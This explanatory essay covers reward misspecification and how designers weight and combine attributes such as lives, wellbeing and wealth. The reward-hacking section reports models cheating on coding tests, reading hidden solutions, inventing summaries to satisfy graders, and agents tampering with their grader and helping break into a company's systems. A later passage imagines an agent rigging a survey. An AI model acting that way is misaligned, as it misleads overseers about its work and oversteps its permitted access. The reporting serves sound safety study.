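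In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, diabetes treatment and a video game, then scored the results with the true rewards. In five cases, more capable agents scored worse on the true reward. This happened with only one of the four rewards that had wrong weights, but with four of the five that used the wrong quantities or measured them in too narrow an area. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights are safer than the other faults.

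In four cases, behaviour changed suddenly as the agent's neural network grew. In one, the agent controlled cars joining a highway and was rewarded for high average speed instead of short journeys. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move faster but left the ramp passengers stuck.

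In the COVID simulation, the faulty reward counted health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many people would prefer that policy, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the unrest it might cause.

Pan and colleagues found that the faulty and true rewards were strongly positively correlated in most cases, including some where optimisation did harm, so checking that the two usually agree would not have been enough to catch these problems. But greater capability was not always harmful. In the video game, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points.

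### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way the designer did not want. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from language models that write code, where the measure is a set of automatic tests and the aim is a working program. These studies mostly examine finished models, so they show habits that the models may have learned from rewards but not how the models learned them.

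METR, which evaluates AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 by inspecting suspiciously high scores on research-engineering tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Where its staff found cheating, they read every run of that type of task and found many more attempts. Most of these had failed, so they had not produced high scores. Instructions not to cheat helped little. In figures that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat and 70% with a request not to reward hack.

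Newer models can respond better to instructions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives models 89 tasks with the hidden tests and solutions left accessible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked at these hidden files in 15.9% of runs under the first of four prompts and in none under the last, which told it not to read the folder. GLM-5.2's rate fell from 25.0% under the first prompt to 3.4% under the third. In one run under the strictest prompt, GLM-5.2's reasoning included the idea that a ban on reading the files might not prohibit running them.

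Training seems to be part of why models exploit badly measured outcomes. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a file that should contain an article to summarise is empty, and the grader checks only the format of the answer. A model games the test if it makes up a summary without mentioning that the file is empty. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average it rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training was on code.

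How often models cheat depends heavily on the test. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, blocked access to the answers, and nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, recorded attempts to cheat in only 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%, across fourteen models. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Both results can hold, because almost every model can cheat occasionally even if few runs involve cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns against pooling their rates, because they differ in what they count and how much opportunity to cheat they offer. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, but clearer evidence that they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

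The most serious case was in the summer of 2026. According to Brennan and colleagues, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks, and about 700 of them later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

### Rewarding a reading that the agent can change

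An agent that deals with people may influence its score in the ordinary course of its work, whereas a coding agent has to find a way to get at its grader. In another setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a customer service model must send each simulated customer a link for rating the conversation. Some customers are friendly and others hostile. The model can raise its average rating by not sending the link to hostile customers, so the test measures how much more often it omits the link for them than for friendly ones.

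The settlement's agent could do the same with a wellbeing survey. Suppose 80 settlers would answer 8 out of 10 and the other 20 would answer 3, for an average of 7. If the agent schedules the survey for a day when those 20 are working in the far fields, the average becomes 8. Rescheduling takes much less effort than raising all 20 from 3 to 8, which would produce the same average.

This differs from choosing a poor measure, because the survey may have been accurate for years while nobody who controlled the timetable had a reason to distort it. Its past accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform as a reward. The designer can have someone else run the survey, choose respondents at random and follow up the people who don't answer, but the agent may still be able to flatter or frighten the respondents. Penalizing this requires a way to detect it, which gives the agent another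 measurement to influence.

### More attributes, more measures and penalties for side effects

Adding the missing attribute is an obvious and often good fix. If the reward in the budget example becomes ln x + ln y, the agent chooses the even split. But the theorem still applies if even one attribute is missing, and Bond and colleagues found that people often miss up to half of their own objectives. Each added attribute also needs a weight, which can be wrong, and during training the agent can learn to earn an easy reward while neglecting a hard one.

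Shi and Knox suggest using several measures at once when the agent could game a single one, and this would help with the survey. The 20 settlers who missed the survey will still appear in the clinic's records and among the people who move away. Using several measures works best when they fail for different reasons. Neth notes that all of them can still miss the same thing.

A side-effect penalty discourages the agent from changing things it was not asked to change, so the designer doesn't have to list everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent could keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the reward valued the others correctly, each gain in reward would be an equal gain in true utility. They add that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. One proposal they cite compares the world with how it would have been if the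 agent had never existed, and penalises large differences.

The size of the penalty is a trade-off rate too. Suppose the settlement starts at (2, 8) and the agent loses λ points for each million by which clinic spending departs from 8. The agent closes the clinic if λ is below 1, because moving money to trade always raises its score, and changes nothing if λ is above 1, though an even split would be better for everyone. No value of λ makes the even split the agent's single best choice. A penalty of λ times the square of the change can, but only at λ = 1/6, and finding that value requires already knowing that the even split is best. Brennan and colleagues make the related point that a large enough task reward outweighs any finite penalty.

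### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than taking it literally. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there, so the reward is only weak evidence of what the designer would want in situations they never considered.

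The method starts with many candidate true rewards, each with its own weights w. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well by the true one:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × expected true score in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate how likely each candidate is.

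In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design*, a robot has to reach a target by crossing dirt and, where necessary, grass. The designer didn't think of lava, and the training map has none. One candidate for the intended reward ignores lava, and another gives −100 for touching it. Both produce the same behaviour on the training map, so the written reward gives the robot no reason to favour either. Suppose a new map has a shortcut across lava that saves two points' worth of walking. A robot that follows the written reward literally takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst plausible candidate compares a gain of 2 with a possible loss of 100 and walks around the lava.

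Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5% lava. Their robots entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally, even when they had only raw sensor data and no lava detector. The method worked much less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the robot then had to infer the candidate rewards from behaviour planned on those labels instead of on the raw data. The researchers also tried two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on the new map, where one registered lava as the target. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both detected.

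A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also handles only reward functions that are weighted sums, and it requires so much planning that it was limited to small worlds.

The method protects against omitted attributes only if they were absent when the designer tested the reward. Suppose loneliness was present in the settlement's simulator, the trained agent made it worse, and the designer didn't notice. The method assumes that the designer was roughly satisfied with what happened in training, so the agent would conclude that loneliness matters little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will need to ask designers follow-up questions. A question about loneliness would help here, but the agent would have to be uncertain enough to ask it.

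## What a weight means and how designers set it

If the settlers say that loneliness matters, the designer can add it to the reward function, but must decide how much it counts. In a weighted sum, the designer does this by choosing a weight, the number that multiplies an attribute before it is added to the others. A weight has no definite meaning until we know the unit and the range of the attribute it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 on survival therefore doesn't by itself make survival half of what matters, although people often read weights as measures of importance.

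### Why units and ranges matter

Suppose the designer gives all three attributes a weight of 1 and adds up survivors, wellbeing and dollars per person. Cautious scores 20,104, Balanced 40,104 and Growth 80,096, so Growth wins. One survivor counts the same as one extra dollar per person, which makes a life worth $100 in a settlement of 100 people. If the designer keeps the same plans and weights but records wealth in millions of dollars, the scores become 104.02, 104.04 and 96.08, and Balanced wins.

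The usual remedy is to rescale each attribute so that the worst available value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

scaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

Across the three plans, survival ranges from 90 to 99, wellbeing from 5 to 7, and wealth from $20,000 to $80,000. In the last column, each attribute has a weight of one third.

| Plan | Survival | Wellbeing | Wealth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
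| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Balanced | 0.78 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Growth | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

Even equal weights put a price on a life, and changing the weights changes that price. The best survival figure is nine lives higher than the worst, and the best wealth figure is $60,000 per person higher than the worst. Equal weights count these two differences the same, so one life is worth about $6,667 per person, or $667,000 across the original 100 settlers.

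| Weights (survival, wellbeing, wealth) | Best plan | Implied price of a life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Cautious | $5.3 million |
| One third each | Balanced | $667,000 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Growth | $83,000 |

Suppose somebody adds a plan that leaves 50 people alive, with wellbeing 5 and $20,000 each. It is no better than Cautious on anything and much worse on survival, so nobody would choose it. But the survival scale then runs from 50 to 99, so each life is a smaller share of it. With equal weights, Growth now beats Balanced by 0.77 to 0.76, and the price of a life falls to about $122,000.

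The designer should therefore fix the scales before looking at the options, and change the weights if the scales change. Multiplying the survival weight by 49/9, the ratio of the new range to the old one, restores the old trade-off and ranks Balanced first again. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, because the agent keeps discovering new policies. If the software rescales each attribute by the worst and best results so far, one disastrous run in which half the settlers die could cut the value of a life, relative to the other attributes, by about four fifths.

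Equal weights aren't neutral on fixed scales either. If survival runs from 0 to 100, wellbeing from 0 to 10 and wealth from $0 to $100,000, equal weights give Growth the highest score and imply a price of $100,000 for a life. Someone still has to decide whether that price is acceptable.

### Swing weighting

The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* warns analysts not to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, safety is important to someone buying a family car, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it barely helps to choose between them. The guide recommends swing weighting, in which people judge how much the difference between the worst and best level of each attribute matters to them.

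The designer could ask the settlers to imagine a plan with the worst level of every attribute (90 survivors, wellbeing of 5 and $20,000 each) and choose the one attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. Suppose they choose survival. That improvement gets 100 points, and they rate the other two improvements against it, giving 60 to wealth and 40 to wellbeing. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for survival, 0.3 for wealth and 0.2 for wellbeing. With these weights, Balanced scores 0.69, Cautious 0.50 and Growth 0.40, and a life is worth about $1.1 million.

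This works only if people adjust their ratings when the range changes. Adding the 50-survivor plan to the list widens the survival swing from nine lives to 49, so the wealth rating should fall from 60 to about 11 and the wellbeing rating from 40 to about 7. If a settler still answers 60 and 40 because money and wellbeing feel about that important, Growth gets the highest score.

Some official exercises for setting weights don't mention a range. The US organ transplant network, for example, has used public exercises to help set weights for ranking patients. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important when all else is equal, according to the network's description quoted in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026). A reasonable answer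 would depend on whether the difference in distance is ten miles or a thousand.

Swing weights usually come from a group discussion, and small disagreements can change which option ranks first. In the UK guide's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 when one criterion has 50% of the weight. Raising that share to 60%, and lowering two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The guide recommends recording disagreements that the group can't resolve and testing whether they change the ranking.

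### Asking for the trade-off rate

The designer can also ask directly for the trade-off rates, meaning how much richer each settler would have to be to make up for one more death or one point less wellbeing. Suppose the answers are $20,000 and $15,000. Balanced has two more deaths than Cautious (a loss of $40,000 per settler), but it adds two points of wellbeing (a gain of $30,000) and $20,000 in wealth, for a net gain of $10,000. Growth has seven more deaths than Balanced (a loss of $140,000) and one point less wellbeing (a loss of $15,000), but it adds only $40,000 in wealth, for a net loss of $115,000. Balanced is therefore the best of the three. The calculation doesn't use the worst and best plans, so adding a terrible plan doesn't affect the result.

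These questions are hard to answer, and many people will not have an exact figure in mind. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study on invasive species, lets people give ranges instead. Each range rules out some weights and leaves a set of acceptable ones.

Suppose the settlers say only that a life is worth between $10,000 and $30,000 per person, and keep their answer about wellbeing the same. Balanced then beats Growth at every value in that range, but it beats Cautious only if a life is worth less than $25,000 per person. The settlers therefore only need to decide whether a life is worth more or less than $25,000 per person, or $2.5 million in total.

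If they can't agree on that, the designer can still choose a policy that limits the worst-case shortfall. Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one under a given reward function. Over the settlers' range, Balanced is never more than $10,000 per person worse than the best plan, while Cautious can be $30,000 worse, so the method selects Balanced.

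Boutilier also warns that people may confuse the reward for being in a situation with the long-term value of being there. A settler asked to rate a full grain store may be thinking of how it will get everyone through the winter, which the reward for survival already counts. Designers can avoid much of this confusion by asking about the outcomes of a complete run.

### Prices for lives and wellbeing

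Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that the designer can add them without separate weights. The prices then serve as the weights, but governments and economists have already estimated some of them. One is the value of a statistical life, estimated from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $11.6 million for 2020. At that value, cutting one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142. Doing so for 100,000 people prevents one death on average and is worth $14.2 million.

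This figure is a useful check on weights chosen because they looked sensible. With equal weights on the original three plans, the implied price of a life is less than a twentieth of the figure. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which look very protective of life, it is still well under half. To match the figure, the designer would have to give survival about 21 times the weight of wealth.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, at £13,000 per person per year in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a policy raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 per person in each year. Rachel Reeves, the UK's finance minister, still cited the 2021 guidance in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

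The £13,000 is a value per year, so the comparison for the settlement depends on how long the improvement in wellbeing lasts. At the US price, the two extra deaths under Balanced cost $28.4 million, while the extra wealth is worth about $2 million. If we treat the settlement's wellbeing score as life satisfaction and convert £13,000 to roughly $17,000, two more points for 100 people are worth about $3.4 million a year. Ignoring inflation and discounting, Balanced therefore beats Cautious only if the improvement lasts at least about eight years. The settlement's table doesn't include a duration, and someone choosing weights between 0 and 1 might not notice that one is needed.

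There are several problems with using these prices in a reward function.

The price of a life applies to small risks. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising policies, says the equivalent British figure "is not the value of a life". It adds that such figures are averages from samples of the population and aren't meant for emergencies or rescues. Two extra deaths among 100 settlers mean a risk of 1 in 50 for each settler, far above 1 in 100,000. If a settler is trapped in a mine, the agent shouldn't use $14.2 million as a limit on what to spend on the rescue.

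People also disagree about whether every life should get the same price. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a US regulator, adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, then withdrew it in February 2026. The withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had written that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach. Using one price for everyone is simpler, but it is also a moral choice, because saving a child usually saves more years of life.

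Prices for the same outcome can vary with the official body and the method used. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) compares British values for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life in full health. NICE, which advises on treatments for the National Health Service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000, while the health department uses £70,000 to appraise policies. HM Treasury's wellbeing guidance describes a study for a water company that valued the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000, based on the life satisfaction of customers who had experienced it. Surveys that asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk gave a comparable figure of about £102,000. For sewage flooding outside the home, the life satisfaction method gave about £16,000 and the surveys about £7,000.

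The wellbeing price also rests on two strong assumptions: that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everybody. A settlement that wanted to help its most miserable members first would have to reject the first assumption or add a separate term for them.

Some people would prefer not to price lives at all, and the Regulatory Policy Committee notes the worry that such methods miss things like dignity and independence, which are hard to quantify. But according to the Green Book, an appraisal that doesn't value reductions in the risk of death effectively treats safety as worth nothing. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency is dropping its longstanding practice of calculating the economic benefits of better health when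 it sets pollution limits. Officials can still consider unpriced deaths when they make a decision, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum can't take into account anything left out of that sum.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

Many designers set weights by trial and error, which can take a lot of work. In an experiment in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people tuning eight weights by hand went through about 40 versions, even with a score to guide them. A more systematic approach is to show people pairs of outcomes, ask which they prefer, and work out which weights would explain their answers, so that nobody has to name a weight or a price.

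Shi and Knox treat this as a search through a shrinking region of possible weights. Suppose there are two attributes, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. (Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both changes no ranking.) At the start, w₁ could be anything from 0 to 1. The designer asks a settler to choose between an outcome that scores 3 on the first attribute and 1 on the second, written (3, 1), and another that scores (1, 2). If the settler prefers (3, 1), then

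3w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + 2w₂

which simplifies to 2w₁ > w₂. Since w₂ = 1 − w₁, the first weight must be above 1/3.

The best next question splits the remaining interval, from 1/3 to 1, in half at 2/3. A person whose first weight was exactly 2/3 would be indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 3), so if the settler prefers (1, 3), the first weight must be below 2/3. A choice between (2, 1) and (1, 2) then tests whether it is above or below 1/2. Ten more questions that each halve the interval would leave it about a thousandth as wide.

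With three or more attributes, the region becomes a polygon or a higher-dimensional shape, and each answer removes the part that conflicts with it. The method chooses a question whose dividing line passes through a central point of the remaining region, so that either answer removes a large piece. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. For a fixed number of attributes, each tenfold increase in precision adds about the same number of questions.

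Because the outcomes are hypothetical, the designer can pick the most informative pairs and round the numbers to make them easier to read. But some outcomes may then be far outside people's experience. Shi and Knox suggest shifting towards more familiar examples if people struggle.

They present the method without testing it on people. Zilberstein and colleagues tested a related method on 26 members of academic communities to find weights for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared the results of whole allocation systems instead of choosing between patients. For example, one system might result in 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than another, but 55 fewer transplants a year for disadvantaged patients. The screen showed each of the six attributes in its own units, so participants could see the size of every difference.

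The method needed an average of about 40 questions per person, ranging from 17 to 74. Each participant then answered ten more, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of those answers. Excluding answers of "too close to call" raised this to 80%. Thirteen participants had explained their choices in writing, and language models that read their explanations and earlier answers did no better than the weighted sum at predicting their later choices. A weighted sum therefore seems to be a decent summary of how these people chose, though it mispredicted about one in five clear preferences. The sample was small, was not representative of patients or surgeons, and left out people who gave up partway through.

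### When people contradict themselves

Shi and Knox describe their method as conflict-free, because every new question divides the remaining region of weights and either answer leaves some weights that fit. As a result, the method cannot detect a mistake. Suppose a settler's true first weight is 0.6, but they misread the first question and choose (1, 2). The region then runs from 0 to 1/3, which excludes 0.6. If they answer every later question honestly, the estimate rises each time and ends up just below 1/3.

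A designer might suspect an error if every answer after the first pointed the same way. It is more reliable to repeat some early questions in a different form, or to hold some back for testing, as Zilberstein and colleagues did. They also allowed for a margin of error, so an answer in a close case ruled out fewer weights. In simulations with noisy answers, their method had about 30% less error than a rival method that needs nearly as few questions when the answers are perfect.

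A settler's answers can contradict each other for reasons other than carelessness. For example, a settler might prefer Cautious to Balanced, Balanced to Growth, and Growth to Cautious. No weights can produce that cycle, because a weighted sum gives each plan a single score, and if Cautious scores higher than Balanced and Balanced higher than Growth, Cautious must also score higher than Growth. The settler may have been thinking about deaths in one comparison and money in another. The designer can show the settler all three answers and ask which one to change. If the designer fits the closest weights without asking, the settler won't see the conflict, and no one else can resolve it.

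### When people disagree with each other

The participants in the heart study differed widely in their weights. The average weight on years of life gained was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.17. For transplants to patients who are hard to match for biological reasons, the average was 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.16, so some participants cared much more about it than others. Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to train an allocation policy, but noted that averaging is one of many options. Measured by those weights, the new policy achieved 95% of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Someone whose weights were far from the average might judge the two policies differently.

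Averaging settlers' weights is also less straightforward than it looks. Suppose one settler has weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the original scales and wants Cautious, while another has weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and wants Growth. Their average weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 select Balanced, which looks like a fair compromise because it is both settlers' second choice.

Now suppose the designer measures survival from 50 to 99 and adjusts each settler's weights to keep their trade-off rates the same. The average of the new weights selects Growth, even though neither settler has changed their mind. If the designer instead converts each settler's weights into dollars per life and per point of wellbeing and averages those prices, Cautious wins narrowly.

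| What the designer averages | Resulting price of a life | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with survival from 90 to 99 | $667,000 | Balanced |
| Weights, with survival from 50 to 99 | $283,000 | Growth |
| Dollar prices | $2.7 million | Cautious |

Each method gives the two settlers different amounts of influence. Averaging dollar prices favours the settler who cares little about money, because that settler puts a very high dollar price on everything else. The heart study averaged weights that added up to 1 for each person, on attributes scaled from 0 to 1, so its result depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose. Before averaging, the designer should at least check which plan ranks highest under each settler's weights, and whether a different but equally reasonable average would change the group's choice.

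## Adding, multiplying and setting minimums, and why survival is a special case

In a weighted sum, a gain in one attribute can always make up for a loss in another, and the exchange rate stays the same however low the second attribute falls. No choice of weights changes this, so a designer who objects to it has to combine the attributes another way.

### Six forms and what they assume

In the table, x₁, x₂, … are attributes scaled from 0 to 1, and w₁, w₂, … are their weights. The last column shows which plan each form selects for the settlement when survival is scaled over 0 to 100 people, wellbeing over 0 to 10 and wealth over $0 to $100,000. Both sums use equal weights, and the concave function is the square root. The threshold is 95 survivors, and once that is met the designer maximises wealth. The priority order puts survival first.

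| Form | Formula | What it assumes | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … | Any loss can be made up elsewhere, at a fixed rate | Growth |
| Product | x₁ × x₂ × … | Each attribute matters more when the others are high | Growth |
| Minimum | min(x₁, x₂, …) | Only the worst attribute matters | Growth |
| Threshold, then maximise | highest x₂ with x₁ ≥ t | Nothing makes up for falling below t, and going above it adds nothing | Balanced |
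| Strict priority order | highest x₁, with x₂ to break ties | No amount of x₂ makes up for any loss of x₁ | Cautious |
| Sum of concave functions | f(x₁) + f(x₂) + …, where f flattens as it rises | The more there is of an attribute, the less another unit adds | Growth |

Scoring each plan by its lowest attribute selects Growth, the plan with the most deaths. Growth keeps 90 of 100 people alive, which scores 0.9 on survival, and its lowest score is 0.6, for wellbeing. The lowest score for Balanced is 0.4, for wealth. The seven extra deaths don't affect the result because survival is neither plan's lowest score. If the survival scale runs from 90 to 99 people instead, Growth scores 0 on survival and Balanced wins. Taking the minimum makes sense only if 0.6 on one scale is about as bad as 0.6 on another.

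A product is less sensitive to units than a sum. Recording wealth in cents instead of dollars multiplies every plan's score by 100 and doesn't change the ranking. But the position of zero matters a great deal, because a zero on one attribute makes the whole score zero. A product also needs attributes that can't go negative, since two bad scores of −0.5 multiply to a positive 0.25.

Thresholds and priority orders avoid setting an exchange rate, at the cost of some odd choices. A threshold of 95 treats 95 and 100 survivors as equally good and 94 as unacceptable. Under a strict priority order, the agent would spend the whole treasury to make one death a billionth less likely, because wealth matters only when two plans tie exactly on survival. Exact ties almost never happen when the agent is estimating risks. (One Markov reward cannot reproduce most of these forms, so agents that use them usually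 have to keep track of each attribute separately.)

### When adding is justified

Decision analysts can test whether a sum is appropriate by comparing two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, a person ends up either alive and rich or dead and poor. In the second, they end up either alive and poor or dead and rich. Both gambles give a 50% chance of being alive and a 50% chance of being rich.

If being alive adds a points and being rich adds r points, each gamble has an expected score of (a + r)/2, so an additive reward scores them equally whatever the weights. Most people would presumably choose the first gamble, because they can't use wealth if they're dead. A parent who buys life insurance instead gives up money while alive so that the family will be richer if the parent dies. A weighted sum of survival and wealth can't represent either preference.

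Additive independence fails here. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) defines attributes as additively independent if a person's preferences among gambles depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, and not on which outcomes occur together. A utility function can be written as a sum of one function per attribute exactly when this condition holds.

Bacchus and Grove give an example in which being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. A coin toss between having both and having neither offers the same 50% chance of each, but its expected utility is 2.5. Health and wealth together are worth 2 more than the sum of their separate values, so adding a value for health to a value for wealth cannot reproduce these utilities.

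### From survival to multiplication

The case of the dead and the rich leads directly to a product. Let s be 1 if a person is alive and 0 if they are dead, and let v(w) be the value of living with wealth w. If wealth makes no difference to the dead, every outcome in which the person dies has the same utility, which we can set to 0. Then

utility = s × v(w)

The first gamble now scores v(rich)/2 and the second v(poor)/2, so the first is better whenever it is better to be rich than poor.

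The second factor should be the value of living with a given amount of wealth, not the wealth itself. Under s × w, someone alive and penniless gets the same score as someone dead. Writing v(w) = a + w avoids this, where a is the value of being alive without any money. Growth produces $7.2 million in total and Balanced produces $3.88 million, but Balanced keeps seven more people alive. If we add up s × v(w) over the settlers and leave wellbeing aside, Balanced ranks higher when a is more than about $474,000.

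There is also a more general route to the product. Suppose that, for any group of attributes, a person's preferences among gambles on that group stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the remaining attributes. This is a weaker requirement than additive independence. Bacchus and Grove report the standard result that the utility function must then be either a sum or a product of single-attribute functions, plus a constant. Their own numbers fit a product. With h = 1 for healthy, w = 1 for wealthy and 0 otherwise,

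utility = (1 + 2h)(1 + w) − 1

gives 5, 2, 1 and 0. *Expected Utility Networks* (2013) defines independence in terms of such products, so that two attributes are independent if one multiplies utility by the same factor whatever the level of the other. Adding 1 to each of the four numbers gives 6, 3, 2 and 1, and health then triples utility with or without wealth.

Unlike a sick person, who still prefers more money to less, a dead person has no preference in the model above. The general result therefore doesn't strictly apply to death, and we have to rely on the direct argument. If v(w) can fall below zero, meaning that some lives are worse than no life, the formula in that argument also has the uncomfortable consequence of ranking death above those lives.

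### A product reward for sharing electricity

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, used both a sum and a product in a simulated neighbourhood where energy is scarce. Each agent runs a household, an office or a school and decides how much electricity to consume, store, share, buy or sell. One reward discourages overconsumption by the neighbourhood, and the other measures the comfort of the agent's own building. The two rewards conflict, because agents can easily satisfy the first alone by using no electricity and the second alone by using as much as possible.

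The weighted sum is 0.8 times the overconsumption reward plus 0.2 times the comfort reward. The product multiplies the two without weights. Chaput and colleagues describe the product as more punitive because a high score can't make up for a low one: scores of 0.1 and 0.9 multiply to 0.09. An agent with an overconsumption reward of 1 and a comfort reward of 0 would score 0.8 under the sum and 0 under the product.

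Multiplying the scores also loses the judgement that overconsumption matters four times as much as comfort. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 multiply to 0.09 whichever attribute is lower, while the weighted sum is 0.26 if restraint is lower and 0.74 if comfort is lower. A designer can restore the weights as exponents by raising the restraint score to the power 0.8 and the comfort score to the power 0.2 before multiplying.

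With QSOM, one of the two learning algorithms that Chaput and colleagues introduce, average scores across four versions of the neighbourhood ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 for the sum and from 0.81 to 0.85 for the product. The lower scores don't mean that the agents behaved worse under the product, because an agent that scores 0.9 on both attributes gets 0.9 from the sum but 0.81 from the product. The experiment compared learning algorithms, so it doesn't show whether multiplying produced a better balance between restraint and comfort.

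### Concave functions that penalise losses

A sum of concave functions is a softer way to protect the attribute that is doing worst. A function called SFELLA, published in 2022, treats gains and losses differently:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x above 0

f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ for x of 0 or below

A gain of 2 adds 1.10 points and a loss of 2 subtracts 6.39, so making up for that loss would take a gain of about 594 on another attribute. An older function, MORE, uses −e⁻ˣ for both gains and losses. Its score levels off so quickly that no gain could make up for the same loss.

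SFELLA's designers tested both functions in a very small world with a food tile, a drink tile and an empty tile between them. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and drains 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and drains 0.018 food. A plain sum therefore gains 0.01 per step on the food tile and 0.002 on the drink tile, so an agent maximising it would stay on the food tile while its drink fell without limit. Ignoring travel, spending one step in six on food and the rest on drink would increase both by about 0.0017 per step. In the experiment, the agent with the plain sum settled on one resource, while the agents using MORE and SFELLA moved between the two. These agents also needed to track how much of each resource they had collected, since the next unit's value depends on the total so far.

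The designers then added a tile with gold, and collecting the gold uses up food and drink. When they raised the value of gold to 16 times its starting level, the SFELLA agent spent more than six times as long on the gold tile as the MORE agent and ended up with slightly less food and drink. The MORE agent's visits to the gold tile peaked at fairly low values of gold and then declined, because it already had all the gold its function could reward.

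SFELLA's designers also compared it with a threshold method that first tries to reach a set level of safety and then maximises performance. In one of four small worlds, the agent delivers two bottles. Carrying both at once is quicker, but the agent may drop and break one. In some repetitions, the threshold agent's delivery score stopped improving after about 2,000 rounds of training and took until about round 4,000 to catch up with SFELLA's. The designers attribute this to the agent doing nothing when it held two bottles, because it could not put one down and every move towards finishing risked a breakage. SFELLA gives some credit for delivery at every level of safety and made fewer mistakes while learning.

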